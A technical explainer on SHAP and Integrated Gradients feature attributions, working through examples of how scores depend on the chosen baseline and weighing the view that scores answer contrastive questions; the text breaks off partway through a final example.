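# SHAP-style feature attributions: how scores depend on the baseline, and what impossibility theorems show about local attribution

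## How Shapley values divide a prediction among features

A feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a score meant to express its part in that prediction. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the best-known family of such methods and also the name of the software that computes them. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) list clinical trials, intensive-care alerts and cancer diagnosis among the areas where people rely on SHAP or the related method Integrated Gradients.

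SHAP is based on a rule Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the joint winnings of a group of players according to what each player contributes. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko applied the idea to individual predictions before SHAP existed (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). Lundberg and Lee (2017) gave SHAP its name and most of its popularity with *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They observed that six existing explanation methods all had the same form, a constant plus one term per feature, and proposed Shapley values as the principled way to calculate the terms.

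### From a model to a game

Take a bank that scores loan applicants for risk. Its model is a function $f$ that turns a list of $d$ numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, into a single number $f(x)$, and a higher number means a higher risk of default. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose there are only two features. Let $x_1$ be the number of months the applicant is in arrears and $x_2$ the applicant's debt in tens of thousands of dollars, and let

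$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_1 x_2 .$$

Each month of arrears adds one point, plus a further point for every ten thousand dollars of debt, so debt without arrears adds nothing. The term $x_1 x_2$ is an interaction: it depends on both features jointly and cannot be split into separate parts for arrears and debt. An applicant who is one month behind and owes ten thousand dollars has the input $x = (1,1)$ and a risk score of 2. A feature attribution has to divide that 2 between the arrears and the debt.

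Shapley's rule divides a total among the players in a game, so applying it to a model requires first defining the model as a game. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the original setting with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up for work. Given the profit for every possible set of employees, the rule assigns each employee a share. A company can run without one of its employees, but most models need a value for every input, so whoever applies the rule must decide how to define the model's output when a feature is absent.

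That decision defines the value function $v$, which assigns a number $v(S)$ to each coalition $S$. A coalition is any subset of the full feature set $N = \{1, \dots, d\}$. The features in $S$ count as present and keep their values from $x$, while the remaining features, $\bar S$, count as absent. The three common value functions differ in how they handle the absent features.

The simplest takes the absent values from one fixed comparison input $b$, the baseline:

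$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S}) .$$

Here $(x_S, b_{\bar S})$ is an input with the applicant's values for the features in $S$ and the baseline's values for the rest. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) call the resulting scores Baseline Shapley in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*.

The interventional value function replaces the single baseline with a distribution $\mu$ of inputs and averages over it:

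$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{B \sim \mu}\left[ f(x_S, B_{\bar S}) \right] .$$

The absent features' values come from $\mu$, whatever the present features' values are. The name "interventional" comes from causal inference, where intervening on a variable means setting it by hand and leaving everything else as it was. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, specify that the intervention acts on the numbers that go into the computer, not on the applicant's actual finances.

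The conditional value function draws the absent features from their distribution given the present ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[ f(X) \mid X_S = x_S \right] .$$

If the features are independent, the interventional and conditional versions agree. Otherwise they can differ widely. Suppose half of the bank's past applicants had neither arrears nor debt, $(0,0)$, and the other half had both, $(1,1)$, like the present applicant. For the coalition that contains only debt, with $x_2 = 1$, the interventional version takes arrears from all past applicants, so it averages $f(0,1) = 0$ and $f(1,1) = 2$ to get 1. The conditional version uses only past applicants with the same debt, all of whom were also in arrears, so it gives 2.

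### The formula and its axioms

Once $v$ is in place, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \bigr] .$$

The term in square brackets is the marginal contribution of $i$ to the coalition $S$, which is how much the value rises or falls when $i$ joins. The sum runs over every coalition that $i$ could join. The fraction in front is the probability that, when the $d$ features are put in random order, the features ahead of $i$ are exactly the members of $S$. This happens in $|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!$ of the $d!$ possible orders. The Shapley value of $i$ is therefore the average change in value when $i$ is added, taken over all orders in which the features can be added one at a time.

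With two features there are only two orders. Take the single baseline $b = (0,0)$, an applicant with no arrears and no debt. The four coalition values are

$$v(\emptyset) = f(0,0) = 0, \quad v(\{1\}) = f(1,0) = 1, \quad v(\{2\}) = f(0,1) = 0, \quad v(\{1,2\}) = f(1,1) = 2 .$$

If the arrears come first, they add 1, and the debt then adds another 1. If the debt comes first, it adds 0, and the arrears then add 2. Averaging over the two orders gives $\phi_1 = (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5$ for the arrears and $\phi_2 = (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5$ for the debt.

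The usual defence of averaging over orders is that the resulting rule, the Shapley value, is the only one that satisfies four axioms for every possible game.

- Completeness, or efficiency in game theory: the scores add up to the whole difference that the features make, $\sum_i \phi_i(v) = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. With a single baseline that difference is $f(x) - f(b)$, and with a baseline distribution it is $f(x)$ minus the average output.
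- Symmetry: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$. Features that do the same work in every coalition get the same score.
- Null player: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$. A feature that never changes the value gets nothing.
- Additivity over games: $\phi_i(v + w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w)$. The score in a sum of two games is the sum of the scores.

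Shapley's own list had three axioms, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics reproduces in its entry *Shapley value*. The first axiom implies both completeness and the null player condition.

A short proof shows that only one rule satisfies the axioms. It uses simple games $u_T$, which have value 1 when every member of a nonempty set $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. In such a game, features outside $T$ score 0 by the null player axiom. Features inside $T$ get equal scores by symmetry, and the scores sum to 1 by completeness, so each member of $T$ gets $1/|T|$. The same reasoning covers any multiple of $u_T$. Every game with $v(\emptyset) = 0$ can be written in exactly one way as a sum of multiples of these games, so additivity fixes every score. The loan game is $u_{\{1\}} + u_{\{1,2\}}$. The first term gives 1 to the arrears, and the second, which is the interaction, gives 0.5 to each feature.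 The totals are again 1.5 and 0.5.

All of this assumes a value function $v$, which the axioms do not determine. The table applies all three value functions to the same model and applicant, using the two kinds of past applicant described above as the distribution.

| | Single baseline (0,0) | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value with no feature present | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Value with arrears only | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
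| Value with debt only | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Value with both | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Score of arrears | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Score of debt | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The interventional scores are half the single-baseline scores because they average the scores from two baselines. Against the baseline $(0,0)$, the scores are 1.5 and 0.5. Against the baseline $(1,1)$, both are zero, since the applicant does not differ from it. Chen and colleagues point out that an interventional Shapley value is always an average of single-baseline Shapley values, one for each input in the baseline distribution. The conditional scores are equal because, among these past applicants, the value of either feature determines the value of the other.

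### What SHAP software computes

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function, which is hard to estimate. In an example from Chen and colleagues, one feature is a height of 5.879 feet, and a data set may hold only one person of exactly that height, which is too few for a reliable average. Lundberg and Lee therefore suggested assuming that features are independent, which turns the conditional formula into the interventional one. Janzing and colleagues later argued that the interventional formula, which Lundberg and Lee had treated as an approximation, is the right definition.

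Lundberg and Lee also restated the uniqueness result in terms of models, using three properties: local accuracy (another name for completeness), missingness (a feature missing from the input gets a score of zero) and consistency (a feature's score does not fall when its marginal contributions all rise or stay the same). Uniqueness also requires symmetry, which they held could be dropped because it followed from consistency. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives a counterexample to their claim and proves uniqueness with symmetry included.

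SHAP software usually computes the interventional version, using a sample of real inputs, called the background data, as $\mu$. According to the SHAP documentation, KernelExplainer, which works with any model, simulates a missing feature by substituting the values that the feature takes in the background data. The user supplies these data, which may be the whole training set if it is small, a handful of representative points, or a single row, in which case the method reduces to a single baseline. For models built from decision trees, the SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random background rows. If the user supplies none, the tree software uses counts, stored in the model, of how many training examples went down each branch. Chen and colleagues class that variant as a rough estimate of the conditional version. According to its SHAP documentation page, one of the standard components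 for tabular data cuts background sets of more than 100 rows down to 100 by default.

A second approximation comes from the number of coalitions, which doubles with each added feature. Two features make four coalitions, and twenty make more than a million. KernelExplainer therefore evaluates the model on a sample of coalitions and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. Lundberg and Lee chose the regression weights so that the coefficients would equal the Shapley values exactly if the sample contained every coalition. For tree models, a faster algorithm uses the structure of the trees and doesn't need to sample coalitions. More computing time reduces the sampling error but not the dependence on the baseline, because the values being estimated are themselves defined relative to a baseline.

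### Slopes, Integrated Gradients and local responsiveness

Another way to score features starts from slopes. The gradient of $f$ at $x$ gives feature $j$ the partial derivative

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x) ,$$

the rate at which the output changes as $x_j$ moves and the other features stay where they are. In the loan model the slopes are $1 + x_2$ for arrears and $x_1$ for debt, which at $(1,1)$ makes 2 and 1. No baseline enters the calculation.

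*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) argues that the gradient, though a natural counterpart to the coefficients of a linear model, is a poor attribution on its own. In its one-feature counterexample, the output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit, even though it accounts for the whole difference between the output at 2 and the output at 0.

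Integrated Gradients, the method they proposed instead, adds up the slopes along the straight line from a baseline $b$ to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - b_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(b + \alpha (x - b)\bigr)\, d\alpha .$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $b + \alpha(x - b)$ moves from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope along this path, and the factor in front is the distance that feature $j$ moves. The scores sum to $f(x) - f(b)$, so they satisfy completeness. In the one-feature counterexample, the average slope between 0 and 2 is one half and the distance is 2, so the feature's score is 1, the full change in the output.

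For the loan applicant with baseline $(0,0)$, the line runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The arrears get $\int_0^1 (1 + \alpha)\, d\alpha = 1.5$ and the debt gets $\int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha = 0.5$, which match their Shapley values. But the two methods can disagree, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, input $(1,3)$ and baseline $(0,0)$. Because $x_1$ is smaller all along the line, Integrated Gradients gives it the whole output of 1, while the Shapley value gives each feature a half. They concede that preferring one answer to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

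People often read an attribution with a more practical question in mind. A rejected applicant may want to know whether paying off some debt would lower the risk score. This is a question about local responsiveness: how much the output changes when one feature moves slightly from its present value and the others stay fixed. In symbols it is the difference

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_j + t, \dots, x_d) - f(x)$$

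for steps $t$ smaller than some radius $\delta$, a definition that follows the way Bilodeau and colleagues describe a model's behaviour near an input. For a smooth model and a small step, the difference is close to $t$ times the slope. A thousand dollars less debt ($t = -0.1$) takes 0.1 off the applicant's score, and three fewer days in arrears, about a tenth of a month, takes off 0.2. Those figures are the same whatever baseline the bank prefers. The Shapley values are not, and two features with equal slopes at $x$ can get unequal scores.

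## Why features with the same local effect can get different scores

Additive models are the simplest case in which equal slopes lead to unequal scores. In an additive model, the output is a constant plus a sum of functions of one feature each:

$$f(x) = c + g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_d(x_d) .$$

Take a single baseline $b$ and let feature $j$ join some coalition $S$. Its value switches from $b_j$ to $x_j$ while every other value stays put, so all the terms except $g_j$ cancel:

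$$v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S) = g_j(x_j) - g_j(b_j) .$$

The right-hand side is the same for every $S$. The Shapley value is an average of these marginal contributions, and the average of equal numbers is that number, so

$$\phi_j = g_j(x_j) - g_j(b_j) .$$

The score therefore depends on the values of $g_j$ at the input and the baseline, not on its slope at the input, $g_j'(x_j)$. The slope determines how fast the score would change if $x_j$ moved and the baseline stayed fixed, but not the score's size or sign.

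### One input and four baselines

Let $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + 2x_2$ and take the input $(3,1)$. Both slopes are 2 everywhere. With baseline $(b_1, b_2)$, the scores are $2(3 - b_1)$ and $2(1 - b_2)$.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| (3, −2) | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| (4, 1) | 10 | −2 | 0 |

The output at the input is 8, and each pair of scores sums to 8 minus the output at the baseline, as completeness requires. Against $(0,0)$, $x_1$ scores three times as much as $x_2$ because it is three times as far from its baseline value. Against $(2,0)$, the scores are equal because both features are one unit from their baseline values. Against $(3,-2)$, $x_2$ scores higher than $x_1$, which scores zero even though the same change in either feature would still change the output equally. Against $(4,1)$, $x_1$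 has a negative score because its value, 3, is below its baseline value, 4, although raising $x_1$ would still raise the output.

Any pair of scores $s_1$ and $s_2$ is possible, because the baseline values $b_1 = 3 - s_1/2$ and $b_2 = 1 - s_2/2$ produce it. Many of these baselines would be absurd in an application, but the formula allows them.

The meaning of a zero baseline depends on how the modeller codes the data. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model with gender as one of its features. If the modeller codes men as 0, the zero baseline stands for a man, and a man's gender gets a score of 0. If the modeller codes men as 1 and adjusts the model to give the same predictions, the baseline stands for a woman, and his gender gets −10. A baseline at the mean gives the same score under both codings, but no person in the data has the mean value for gender.

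If $g_j$ is curved, the score and the slope can have opposite signs. Suppose one term of an additive model is $g(t) = t(4 - t)$, which rises from 0 at $t = 0$ to a peak of 4 at $t = 2$ and then falls. At $t = 3$ the slope is −2, so a slight increase in the feature lowers the output. But the feature's score is $g(3) - g(0) = 3$ against a baseline of 0, 0 against a baseline of 1, and −1 against a baseline of 2.

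The order of the scores can also change when the baseline stays fixed and the input moves. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) considers several inputs in a region where $f = 3x_1 + x_2$, so $x_1$ has three times the slope of $x_2$ at all of them. With baseline $(0,0)$, Integrated Gradients gives the two features different relative importance at different inputs, a result the paper calls counter-intuitive for $(2,2)$ and $(1.5, 1.5)$. Even an additive model can produce this pattern. Suppose the slope for $x_1$ is 1 up to $x_1 = 1$ and 3 beyond, while the slope for $x_2$ is 3 up to $x_2 = 1$ and 1 beyond. The scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are then 2.5 and 3.5 at $(1.5, 1.5)$, 4 and 4 at $(2,2)$, and 10 and 6 at $(4,4)$. The order changes because the scores include the rise between 0 and 1, where $x_2$ has the larger slope.

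### Interactions and the symmetry axiom

With an interaction, a feature's marginal contribution depends on which features are already present, so a feature's score can depend on the other features' baseline values as well as its own. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$. If $x_1$ joins first, $x_2$ is still at its baseline value and the output changes by $(x_1 - b_1) b_2$. If $x_1$ joins second, the change is $(x_1 - b_1) x_2$. The average over the two orders is

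$$\phi_1 = \frac{(x_1 - b_1)(x_2 + b_2)}{2}, \qquad \text{and by symmetry} \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{(x_2 - b_2)(x_1 + b_1)}{2} .$$

At the input $(2,2)$, the function has slope 2 in both $x_1$ and $x_2$. The baseline $(0,1)$ gives them scores of 3 and 1, while $(1,0)$ gives 1 and 3. The score of $x_1$ also depends on the baseline value of $x_2$. Changing the baseline from $(0,1)$ to $(0,5)$ raises the score of $x_1$ from 3 to 7, even though the baseline value of $x_1$ is still 0.

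This is consistent with the symmetry axiom, although the model treats its two features alike and the input gives them the same value. The axiom applies only to features that make equal contributions to every coalition containing neither of them. Here the only such coalition is the empty one, which has value 0 with baseline $(0,1)$. Adding $x_1$ gives $f(2,1) = 2$, and adding $x_2$ gives $f(0,2) = 0$. The contributions differ, so the axiom does not apply. It does apply to $2x_1 + 2x_2$ at $(3,1)$ with baseline $(2,0)$, where each feature adds 2 to the empty coalition even though their values differ.

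Sundararajan and Najmi state a version of symmetry for models instead of games. Two features must get equal scores if the model is symmetric in them, their input values are equal and their baseline values are equal. If the baseline is a distribution, it must also be symmetric in the two features. Slopes are not part of this condition either. Their example is $f = x_1 + x_2$, with two independent features that take only the values 1 and 2. If $x_1$ equals 2 with probability $p$ and $x_2$ equals 2 with probability $q$, the scores at $(2,2)$ are $1 - p$ and $1 - q$. With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$, $x_2$ gets nine times the score of $x_1$ because 2 is a rarer value for $x_2$ than for $x_1$.

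### Averaging over background data

With background data the baseline is a random input $B$, and averaging the single-baseline scores of an additive model gives

$$\phi_j = g_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[g_j(B_j)] .$$

In a linear model with coefficients $w_j$, this becomes $w_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, the coefficient times the feature's difference from its background mean $\mu_j$. For $2x_1 + 2x_2$ at $(3,1)$, background data with means $(0,0)$ give scores of 6 and 2, the same as the single baseline $(0,0)$. Background data with means $(3,-2)$ give 0 and 6. Two lenders that use their own past customers as background data could therefore run the same model on the same applicant and rank the applicant's features differently.

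Statisticians used a related measure long before SHAP. Grömping describes "level importance", which Achen advocated in 1982, as a feature's regression coefficient multiplied by the feature's mean. This is the feature's score for an average input against a zero baseline.

In a curved model, replacing the background distribution with its mean can change a feature's score, including its sign. If half of the background values are 0 and half are 4, the earlier function $g(t) = t(4-t)$ is 0 at all of them, so the score at $t = 3$ is $g(3) - 0 = 3$. The mean of the background values is 2, and using it as a single baseline gives $g(3) - g(2) = 3 - 4 = -1$.

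For the product $x_1 x_2$, averaging the two formulas shows that the gap between the scores depends only on the background means:

$$\phi_1 - \phi_2 = x_1 \mu_2 - x_2 \mu_1 .$$

Correlation between the features in the background data raises or lowers both scores by the same amount, so it cannot change which score is higher. At $(2,2)$, the feature with the lower mean gets the higher score. If half the background rows are $(0,1)$ and half are $(1,0)$, the means are equal and each feature scores 2.

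If distant baselines cause the problem, one possible fix is to draw baselines from near the input. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) does this by giving more weight to background points close to $x$. Its motivating example is a model that outputs $2x_2^2$ if $x_1 > 0$ and $-x_2^2$ otherwise. With $x_2 = 2$, the output jumps from −4 to 8 as $x_1$ rises past zero. An input at $x_1 = 0.01$ is much closer to this threshold than one at $x_1 = 1$, yet ordinary SHAP gives $x_1$ the same score at both. The neighbourhood version gives $x_1$ a smaller score further from the threshold.

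Ghalebikesabi and colleagues note that all the scores converge to zero as the neighbourhood shrinks, so narrowing it does not turn a score into a slope. In the linear formula, the distance $x_j - \mu_j$ goes to zero while the coefficient stays the same. If the neighbourhood's mean is exactly $x$, every feature of a linear model scores zero at any width.

*VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) avoids this cancellation by using as its value function the variance of the output when the absent features vary randomly around $x$. A feature's score then reflects how much fixing its value reduces that variance. In a linear model with independent perturbations, the score is $-w_j^2$ times the variance of the feature's perturbation, so it depends on the size of the slope but not its sign. The score also still depends on the data, because each perturbation's variance is set in proportion to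 the feature's variance in the training set. In $2x_1 + 2x_2$, if $x_1$ has four times the training variance of $x_2$, its score is four times as large in magnitude.

### Integrated Gradients in the same examples

In an additive model, Integrated Gradients gives exactly the Shapley scores. The slope of $f$ in feature $j$ depends only on $x_j$, and integrating it from $b_j$ to $x_j$ gives $g_j(x_j) - g_j(b_j)$ by the fundamental theorem of calculus. All the numbers in the four-baseline table therefore hold for Integrated Gradients as well. Features with equal slopes at the input can still get different scores because the method integrates the slopes along the whole path from the baseline, not just at the input.

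Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value also give the same scores for the product $x_1 x_2$. A fraction $\alpha$ of the way from baseline to input, the slope in $x_1$ is $b_2 + \alpha(x_2 - b_2)$, which averages $(x_2 + b_2)/2$ along the line. Multiplying that average by $x_1 - b_1$ gives the Shapley formula. The scores match because the Shapley value can also be computed by including each of the other features with probability $q$, taking the expected marginal contribution, and averaging over all $q$ from 0 to 1, a form Chen and colleagues include in their survey. With two features, $x_2$ has its input value with probability $q$ and its baseline value otherwise, so the expected contribution of $x_1$ is $(x_1 - b_1)\bigl(b_2 + q(x_2 - b_2)\bigr)$, which is the expression Integrated Gradients averages, with $q$ in place of $\alpha$.

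Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree while both give unequal scores to features with the same local effect. Sundararajan and Najmi use the example $f = (x_1 + x_2)^3$ with input $(5,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$. This model depends only on the sum of its features, so the two slopes are equal at every point, and both are 108 at the input. Integrated Gradients gives scores of 180 and 36, in proportion to the input values, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46.

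### Three readings of "importance"

People use "a feature's importance" to mean three different quantities: the slope at $x$, the difference from the baseline, and the effect of a specified change. Separating them makes the numbers above easier to understand.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) contrasts the slope with the baseline difference in a model of an investor's capital after ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. Judged by the slopes, $x_2$ ranks higher, because an extra dollar in it returns almost ten times as much as one in $x_1$. If the investor has put \$100,000 into $x_1$ and \$1,000 into $x_2$, the baseline differences reverse the ranking. Against a baseline of nothing invested, $x_1$ accounts for \$105,000 of the final capital and $x_2$ for \$10,000. Both rankings are correct,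 because the slopes are for deciding where to put the next dollar and the baseline differences are for explaining where the \$115,000 came from.

Slopes and attributions have different units. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that a slope is an amount of output per unit of input, while an attribution is an amount of output. Its example is $\sin(x_1) + \cos(x_2)$ at $(0,0)$, where the slopes are 1 and 0 and the contributions, which it takes to be the values of the two terms, are 0 and 1. These contributions depend on an implicit baseline. They are 0 and 1 against a baseline such as $(0, \pi/2)$, where both terms are zero, but both would be 0 against a baseline of $(0,0)$.

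The labels "local" and "global" are little help here because papers use them in opposite ways. Ancona and colleagues call the slope a "local" attribution and the baseline difference a "global" one. For linear models, Chen and colleagues call the coefficient global because it describes the whole model, and the coefficient times the input value local because it describes one prediction. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) uses the labels as Chen and colleagues do.

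A person who wants to act on a prediction often has a particular change in mind. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe a doctor who wants to know how a change in blood pressure would affect a prediction. The relevant quantity is a difference in output like the one that defines local responsiveness, except that the step $h_j$ may be large. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) distinguishes this forward difference, typically for a step of one unit, from the derivative, and warns that the derivative is hard to interpret when the function is curved. For $g(t) = t(4 - t)$ at $t = 1$, the slope is 2, but a step of one unit adds 1 and a step of two units adds nothing.

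In a linear model, the slope is $w_j$, the baseline score is $w_j(x_j - b_j)$ and the effect of a specified change is $w_j h_j$. Two features with equal coefficients therefore have the same slope, but either one can have the higher baseline score or the larger effect, because $x_j - b_j$ and $h_j$ can differ between features. If the investor can add \$20,000 to $x_1$ but only \$1,000 to $x_2$, the larger gain comes from $x_1$ (\$21,000 against \$10,000), despite its lower slope.

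For an additive model, the baseline score of feature $j$ is also the amount by which the output would fall if that feature alone went back to its baseline value. This can fail when features interact. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(2,2)$ with baseline $(0,1)$, returning $x_1$ to 0 lowers the output by 4, and returning $x_2$ to 1 lowers it by 2. The Shapley values are 3 and 1, because they also count each feature's contribution when the other is at its baseline value. The single-feature effects add up to 6, but the output differs from its baseline value by only 4.

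Ancona and colleagues found a similar difference in an image classifier when they compared Integrated Gradients with a method that sets one pixel at a time to zero and records the change in output. They then removed pixels cumulatively, in the order each method ranked them. The single-pixel ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect. They also proved that, unless the model behaves linearly, none of the methods they compared gives scores that add up to the change in output for every set of removed features.

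Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, tested the distinction on a system with known equations. They trained a neural network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-variable example of chaos, and used the equations to calculate separate reference answers for slopes, slopes multiplied by the input, and methods with a user-chosen baseline. They concluded that these families of methods measure different things and do not approximate one true explanation. The families' scores differed most in their signs, a difference that plots of absolute values hide.

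## The view that scores soundly answer a comparison question

Defenders of Shapley scores accept the last section's arithmetic but deny that it reveals a fault. In their view, a score is a feature's share of the difference between the model's output for the given input and its output at the baseline. Two features with equal slopes can have unequal shares, just as two investments with the same rate of return can earn different amounts.

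### Only one way to divide the difference

Once someone has chosen the value function, the four axioms determine every score. The earlier proof wrote each game as a sum of multiples of the simple games $u_T$, which game theorists call unanimity games. The multiples, known as Harsanyi dividends, come from working upwards from the smallest coalitions:

$$h(T) = v(T) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{\emptyset \neq L \subsetneq T} h(L) .$$

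The dividend $h(T)$ is what the members of $T$ achieve together beyond what the smaller groups among them already account for. As in the earlier proof, the members of $T$ share it equally, which gives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{h(T)}{|T|} .$$

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, recommend this form to newcomers as more intuitive than the average over orders.

A three-player game in Narahari's *The Shapley Value* (2012) is a good test. A coalition earns 300 if it contains player 1 and at least one other player, and nothing otherwise. The pairs $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$ each have a dividend of 300. All three players together still earn only 300, so their dividend is $300 - 600 = -300$. Splitting each dividend equally among its members gives player 1 $150 + 150 - 100 = 200$ and the other two players $150 - 100 = 50$ each.

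Any other division of the 300 breaks an axiom. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (Feys, 2026) replaces the null player axiom with a requirement that a player who contributes nothing still receives a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the average payoff. Only one rule satisfies this requirement and the other axioms, a blend of the Shapley value and equal division. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, Narahari's players would get 150, 75 and 75. Feys justifies the change on the grounds that people who cannot contribute to society may still deserve a share. That reason does not apply to models, where the blended rule would credit features that the model does not use, so the null player axiom is, if anything, easier to defend for features than for people.

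Sundararajan and colleagues argue similarly for Integrated Gradients. Slopes can be added up along many paths from baseline to input, and each path gives its own attribution. They prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to two interchangeable features with equal input values and equal baseline values. They acknowledge that averaging over several paths, as the Shapley value does, can satisfy the same axioms.

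The scores are unique only for a given value function, and critics dispute how to choose one. Defenders reply that the choice is up to whoever asks for the explanation.

### A new baseline is a new question

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, treat an attribution as a contrastive explanation of why the model gave this output rather than the output at some reference input. They take the idea from cognitive psychology, where several studies argue that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites a review of the social sciences for the same point, and *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) more or less assumes that people who ask about an algorithm's prediction have a contrasting outcome in mind.

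On this reading, the four-baseline table for $2x_1 + 2x_2$ contains correct answers to four different questions. The baseline $(0,0)$ sets the question of why the output at $(3,1)$ is 8 rather than 0, and $x_1$ accounts for 6 of that difference. The baseline $(3,-2)$ sets the question of why the output is 8 rather than 2. Both inputs have $x_1 = 3$, so $x_1$ explains none of the difference and its correct score is zero. Identical scores under these two baselines would be wrong for at least one of the questions.

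Merrick and Taly give the example of grading software that assigns a student's work a B+. A useful explanation would compare the work with submissions that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all submissions. They also tested the idea on a loan-default model trained on data from Lending Club, an online lender. The model gave one high-income applicant a risk score of 0.28, high enough for a rejection. Compared with all applications, whose average score was 0.14, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00 to two decimal places. Compared with accepted applications only, whose average was 0.05, they contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the highest score in both comparisons, at 0.10 and 0.11. These shifts are small but far larger than the sampling error, which was below 0.001. An applicant who saw only the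 first set of scores would conclude that credit score and income had nothing to do with the rejection.

A score is harder to interpret when the baseline is a distribution, because it then averages many different comparisons. For example, a bike-rental model predicted 210 rentals for one hour, and the time of day had an average score of only 3. Yet the time of day had the largest absolute score in more than 60% of the comparisons with single reference inputs. The average was small because positive scores against some references mostly cancelled negative scores against others. Merrick and Taly therefore advise checking the spread of the scores before relying on the average, and they group references that give similar scores.

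The average can also be imprecise. With 100 randomly chosen references, the default limit in one of SHAP's standard components, the 95% confidence interval for the time of day ran from −36 to 15, so even the sign was uncertain. With the full test set, the interval ran from 0.0 to 5.1.

If the reference distribution is badly chosen, the scores can be exact for a comparison the user didn't intend. In a model that predicts whether a person earns more than \$50,000 a year, Merrick and Taly drew reference values uniformly from the whole range of each feature. Almost the entire attribution, −0.79, went to capital gains. The person had no capital gains, but neither did over 90% of the people in the data. Uniform sampling almost never produces a value of exactly zero, so the method compared this person with references that almost all had capital gains. Merrick and Taly conclude that the person who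 wants the explanation must choose the references deliberately, so their defence assumes that this person knows there is a choice to make.

### What slopes leave out

The obvious alternative to a baseline score is the slope, and defenders argue that it fails at explaining an output. Their standard case is the earlier one-feature counterexample,

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x) ,$$

whose slope at $x = 2$ is 0 although the output there is 1 higher than at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues turn the failure into an axiom, which they call sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature only and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both satisfy it. Features that match the baseline score zero, so completeness assigns the whole difference to the one feature that changed. Sundararajan and colleagues add that gradients in image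 networks tend to highlight irrelevant pixels for this reason.

With two features, the problem also affects a second simple measure, the change in output when one feature returns to its baseline value. Let $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, with input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$. Both slopes are 0 at the input, and returning either feature to 0 leaves the output at 1, so both measures give each feature a score of 0, as if neither mattered. The Shapley value gives each feature a half, because the feature added first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing, averaged over both orders.

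These examples are decisive against using slopes to explain where the output came from, but not against using them to predict the effect of small changes. At $x = 2$ in the first example, the slope of 0 correctly indicates that reducing $x$ slightly won't change the output. The score of 1 doesn't show this, and with a baseline of 1.5 the score would also be 0.

### Scores as heights

Enouen and Liu argue that much of the criticism of SHAP confuses the height of a function with its slope. Their example is

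$$f(x_1, x_2) = \cos(2\pi x_1) + \sin(2\pi x_2) ,$$

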